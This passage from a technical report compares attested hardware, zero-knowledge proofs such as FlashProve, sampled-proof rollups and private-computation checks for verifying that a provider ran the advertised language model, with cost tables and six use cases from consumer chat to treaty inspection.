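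The table compares attested hardware with FlashProve, the only fast prover so far for a model of this size.

| | Attested hardware | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The chip, its maker and everyone with access to the server | The proof system and the verifier software |
| Extra computing | 1–27% in most measurements | About 72 times prefill |
| Delay before the customer has evidence | Almost none after start-up | One to four minutes |
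| Largest model in the measurements | 397 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Version of the model | The one served | An integer version |
| Length of text | Tests up to about 32,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Prompt hidden from the provider | Yes, if the protection holds | No |
| Weights hidden from the customer | Yes | Yes |
| Weights hidden from the data centre | Yes, if the protection holds | No |
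| Maturity | Commercial services, with recent breaches | Prototype |

Customers often buy attested inference to keep their prompts secret, and a proof alone doesn't hide prompts from the provider. A hospital that doesn't want its provider to read patients' records therefore needs attested hardware or encrypted computation, even if it also asks for proofs.

### The price of one proof

FlashProve takes about 9.3 GPU-seconds per request in a full batch, compared with 58 for a request on its own, according to Pogorelec's figures. GPU rental rates vary, so the table shows the cost of both at three assumed rates.

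| Assumed H100 rate | Request in a batch of 24 | Request proved alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per hour | 0.5 cents | 3.2 cents |
| $3 per hour | 0.8 cents | 4.8 cents |
| $4 per hour | 1.0 cents | 6.4 cents |

Solberg's figure for Sable, based on public GPU prices, is 1.6 cents per 1,024 tokens, so the results for the two systems suggest a price of roughly one or two cents. Running the model costs much less. Under the earlier assumptions, inference for a request with a 360-token reply would cost about 0.05 cents at $3 per hour. Attestation would add about 0.001 cents at 3 per cent overhead and 0.012 cents at 27 per cent. A proof in a full batch therefore costs between 60 and 600 times as much as attestation.

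Neither amount is large for a single request. A cent is too much to spend on every chat message but hardly matters for a loan application or a $1,000 payment.

### Attested hardware with occasional proofs

A provider could use attestation for every reply and add proofs for a few, to catch forged reports. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, propose this for networks that sell inference through a blockchain. The hardware signs

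H(q) ‖ H(r) ‖ nonce,

where q is the prompt and r is the reply, and the customer can use the reply immediately. Anyone who disagrees with it can start a dispute game before a deadline. A public random draw also forces the provider to prove some replies, and a provider who fails loses a deposit.

If ρ is the share of replies that need a proof, the average cost is

cost of attested inference + ρ × cost of a proof.

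Chan and colleagues suggest a ρ of about 0.01 and say the system would keep 99 per cent of normal throughput. But they estimate that a proof takes more than 1,000 times as much work as inference, so proving 1 per cent of replies would add at least ten times the work of inference. Their algorithm avoids this by selecting 1 per cent of batches and proving only one reply from each. With 1,000 replies per batch, each reply has a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection, and a provider who altered 300 replies would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of being caught by a proof.

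Disputes would not make up for this, because the design encrypts prompts so that only the protected hardware can read them. Outsiders see only a hash of the prompt and cannot re-run the model from it, so in practice only the customer could raise a dispute. The provider would also have to serve an integer version of the model, or replies it computed honestly could fail the proof.

The reported 99 per cent throughput, 1,400-fold speedup over proving everything and added cost of $0.07 per query come from simulations, not a working network. FlashProve can now prove a request for about a tenth of the simulated cost. The basic idea is still sound, and cheaper proofs make it more practical. Proving 0.1 per cent of requests with 360-token replies would add about 2 per cent to the cost of inference, and the provider could generate the proofs on separate machines.

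### Verification through private computation

If the provider cannot read the prompt, the client can hide a test in it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes a protocol in which the client inserts three test tokens at random positions, arranged so that they do not affect the rest of the prompt. The client knows the scores that the advertised model should give at those positions and compares them with the provider's output. In a 100-token prompt, a provider has a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all three positions. But a provider who runs the right model on all but one token has a 97 per cent chance of leaving out an ordinary token and passing, so the test is much better at detecting a substituted model than a small change. A variant was about 15 times as fast as a zero-knowledge proof for Llama-2-7B, though that comparison predates FlashProve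 and Sable. The protocol assumes public weights, a trusted party to prepare the expected scores and a working method of private computation.

Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, divide the work between two servers instead. Either server may cheat, but the method assumes they do not collude. The client checks the result with information the model's owner publishes alongside the weights, and needs 179 MB of storage for Llama 2-70B instead of 140 GB. The servers do no more work than in ordinary inference. This makes the method attractive for open-weight models if the client can find two operators who will not collude. Computing on encrypted data would require only one server, but Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, consider existing systems far from practical. A working preview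 described in Belfort's *Current limitations* handles one user at a time and at most 513 tokens per request.

### Six uses

At about a cent per proof, price is no longer a reason to limit proofs to high-assurance settings. The choice depends more on how many requests need a proof, how long the user can wait, and whether the suspected cheat has physical access to the hardware. The delays and shares below are estimates.

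| Use | Tolerable delay | Share to prove | Who distrusts whom | Weights secret? | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Seconds | 0.1% or less | Customer distrusts provider or routing service | Often | Attested hardware, with a few proofs |
| Agent authentication | Seconds | Every payment check, but rarely the model | Merchant distrusts the agent's operator | Often | zkVM proof of the payment rules |
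| Contract on a blockchain | Minutes to days | Every reply that moves money | All parties distrust the operator | Usually not | Proof |
| Medical or credit decision | Days to years | Disputed cases and a small sample | Patient, applicant or regulator distrusts the institution | Usually | Proof on demand |
| Safety evaluation | Hours to days | The evaluation, plus a few hundred replies | Evaluator distrusts developer | Usually | Proof |
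| Regulator or treaty partner | Days | A random sample | Inspector distrusts the owner of the chips | Usually | Proof or supervised re-run, with other evidence |

**Consumer chat.** Customers want a reply within seconds and may care more about who reads their messages than about a small chance that the provider substitutes another model. Attested hardware helps with both speed and privacy. A provider can add proofs for a random sample of replies, or for those that customers challenge, as South and colleagues suggest. Customers of a routing service have more reason to ask for proofs, because the service can profit from substituting a model.

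A merchant who sells a laptop to an AI agent needs to know that the buyer authorised the payment, but it matters little which model chose the laptop. Proving the code around the model, as Binding Agent ID does, therefore suits agent authentication, and current zkVMs are fast enough to prove a short check of a spending limit. Proving the forward pass as well would be worthwhile only if the merchant's liability depended on the model, for example if an insurer covered only purchases made by one approved version.

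**Contracts settled on a blockchain.** Suppose a contract pays an insurance claim when a language model decides that a report describes storm damage. Attestation is weakest here because the operator may be an anonymous stranger who keeps the server at home, with all the time and access a physical attack requires. FlashProve's four-minute wait is short compared with the seven-day challenge period of some dispute games, and a cent is a small fee for a payout of thousands of dollars. But a blockchain can't practically process FlashProve's 19 MB proofs, so someone would first have to compress them by recursion. Until then, small models with short proofs are better suited to this use.

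**Medical and credit decisions** may justify a proof because people can dispute them years later. A bank could publish its weight commitment and keep a hash of every application and decision. If a rejected applicant complained two years later, the bank would prove only that decision, using a prover with the latest security fixes. It would therefore pay for proofs only in disputed cases. An old attestation report is harder to rely on because someone may since have found a way to forge such reports. Many credit models are also far smaller than language models, and South and colleagues demonstrated proofs for several traditional kinds of model. A regulator would still have to test the bank's model on many applications to find out whether it discriminates.

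**Safety evaluations.** A shared weight commitment can link an evaluation to the deployed model, and evaluation results can wait for proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, and describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Answering 300 random challenges after the evaluation would take about 47 minutes on one H100 and cost about $2.30 at $3 per hour. That many challenges would probably expose a developer who used another model for 1 per cent of replies. FlashProve's length limit is a bigger obstacle than its price, since tests of an agent's ability to write software or break into computers can run to many thousands of tokens.

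Developers may also want such evidence for themselves. Anthropic lists internal security among the possible uses of provable inference. A developer who suspects an insider of tampering with its servers could check replies by re-running them, which takes much less computation than proving them, but the team doing the checking would need access to the weights. With proofs, fewer people would need that access.

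A state that has agreed by treaty to stop training large models might have to show that its data centres are only serving approved ones. Attestation alone would be weak evidence, because the state has unlimited physical access to its own chips and its rival may not trust the country that made them. Proofs of a random sample of the computations would be stronger, though inspectors would still need network records to rule out other uses of the chips. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says that these tools are not ready to deploy. A pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and working verification tools would allow them to reopen.

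### Deployments

Lagrange Labs, the company behind DeepProve, says its system has generated over 12 million proofs. That total includes any proofs of small models, which probably account for most of it. At DeepProve's published speed for GPT-2, one machine would take about 13 years to prove 12 million replies of 100 tokens each, though a large cluster could do it sooner. The total is therefore better evidence of regular use for small models than for language models. FlashProve remains a prototype, and Attestable calls its results alpha.

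Attested language model inference is already a commercial service. Miller reports that OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before it cut Phala off on 11 November 2026. Proving even 40 billion tokens a day at FlashProve's speed would take about 4,200 H100s and cost roughly $300,000 a day. Larger companies are also interested in attested hardware, and OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference.
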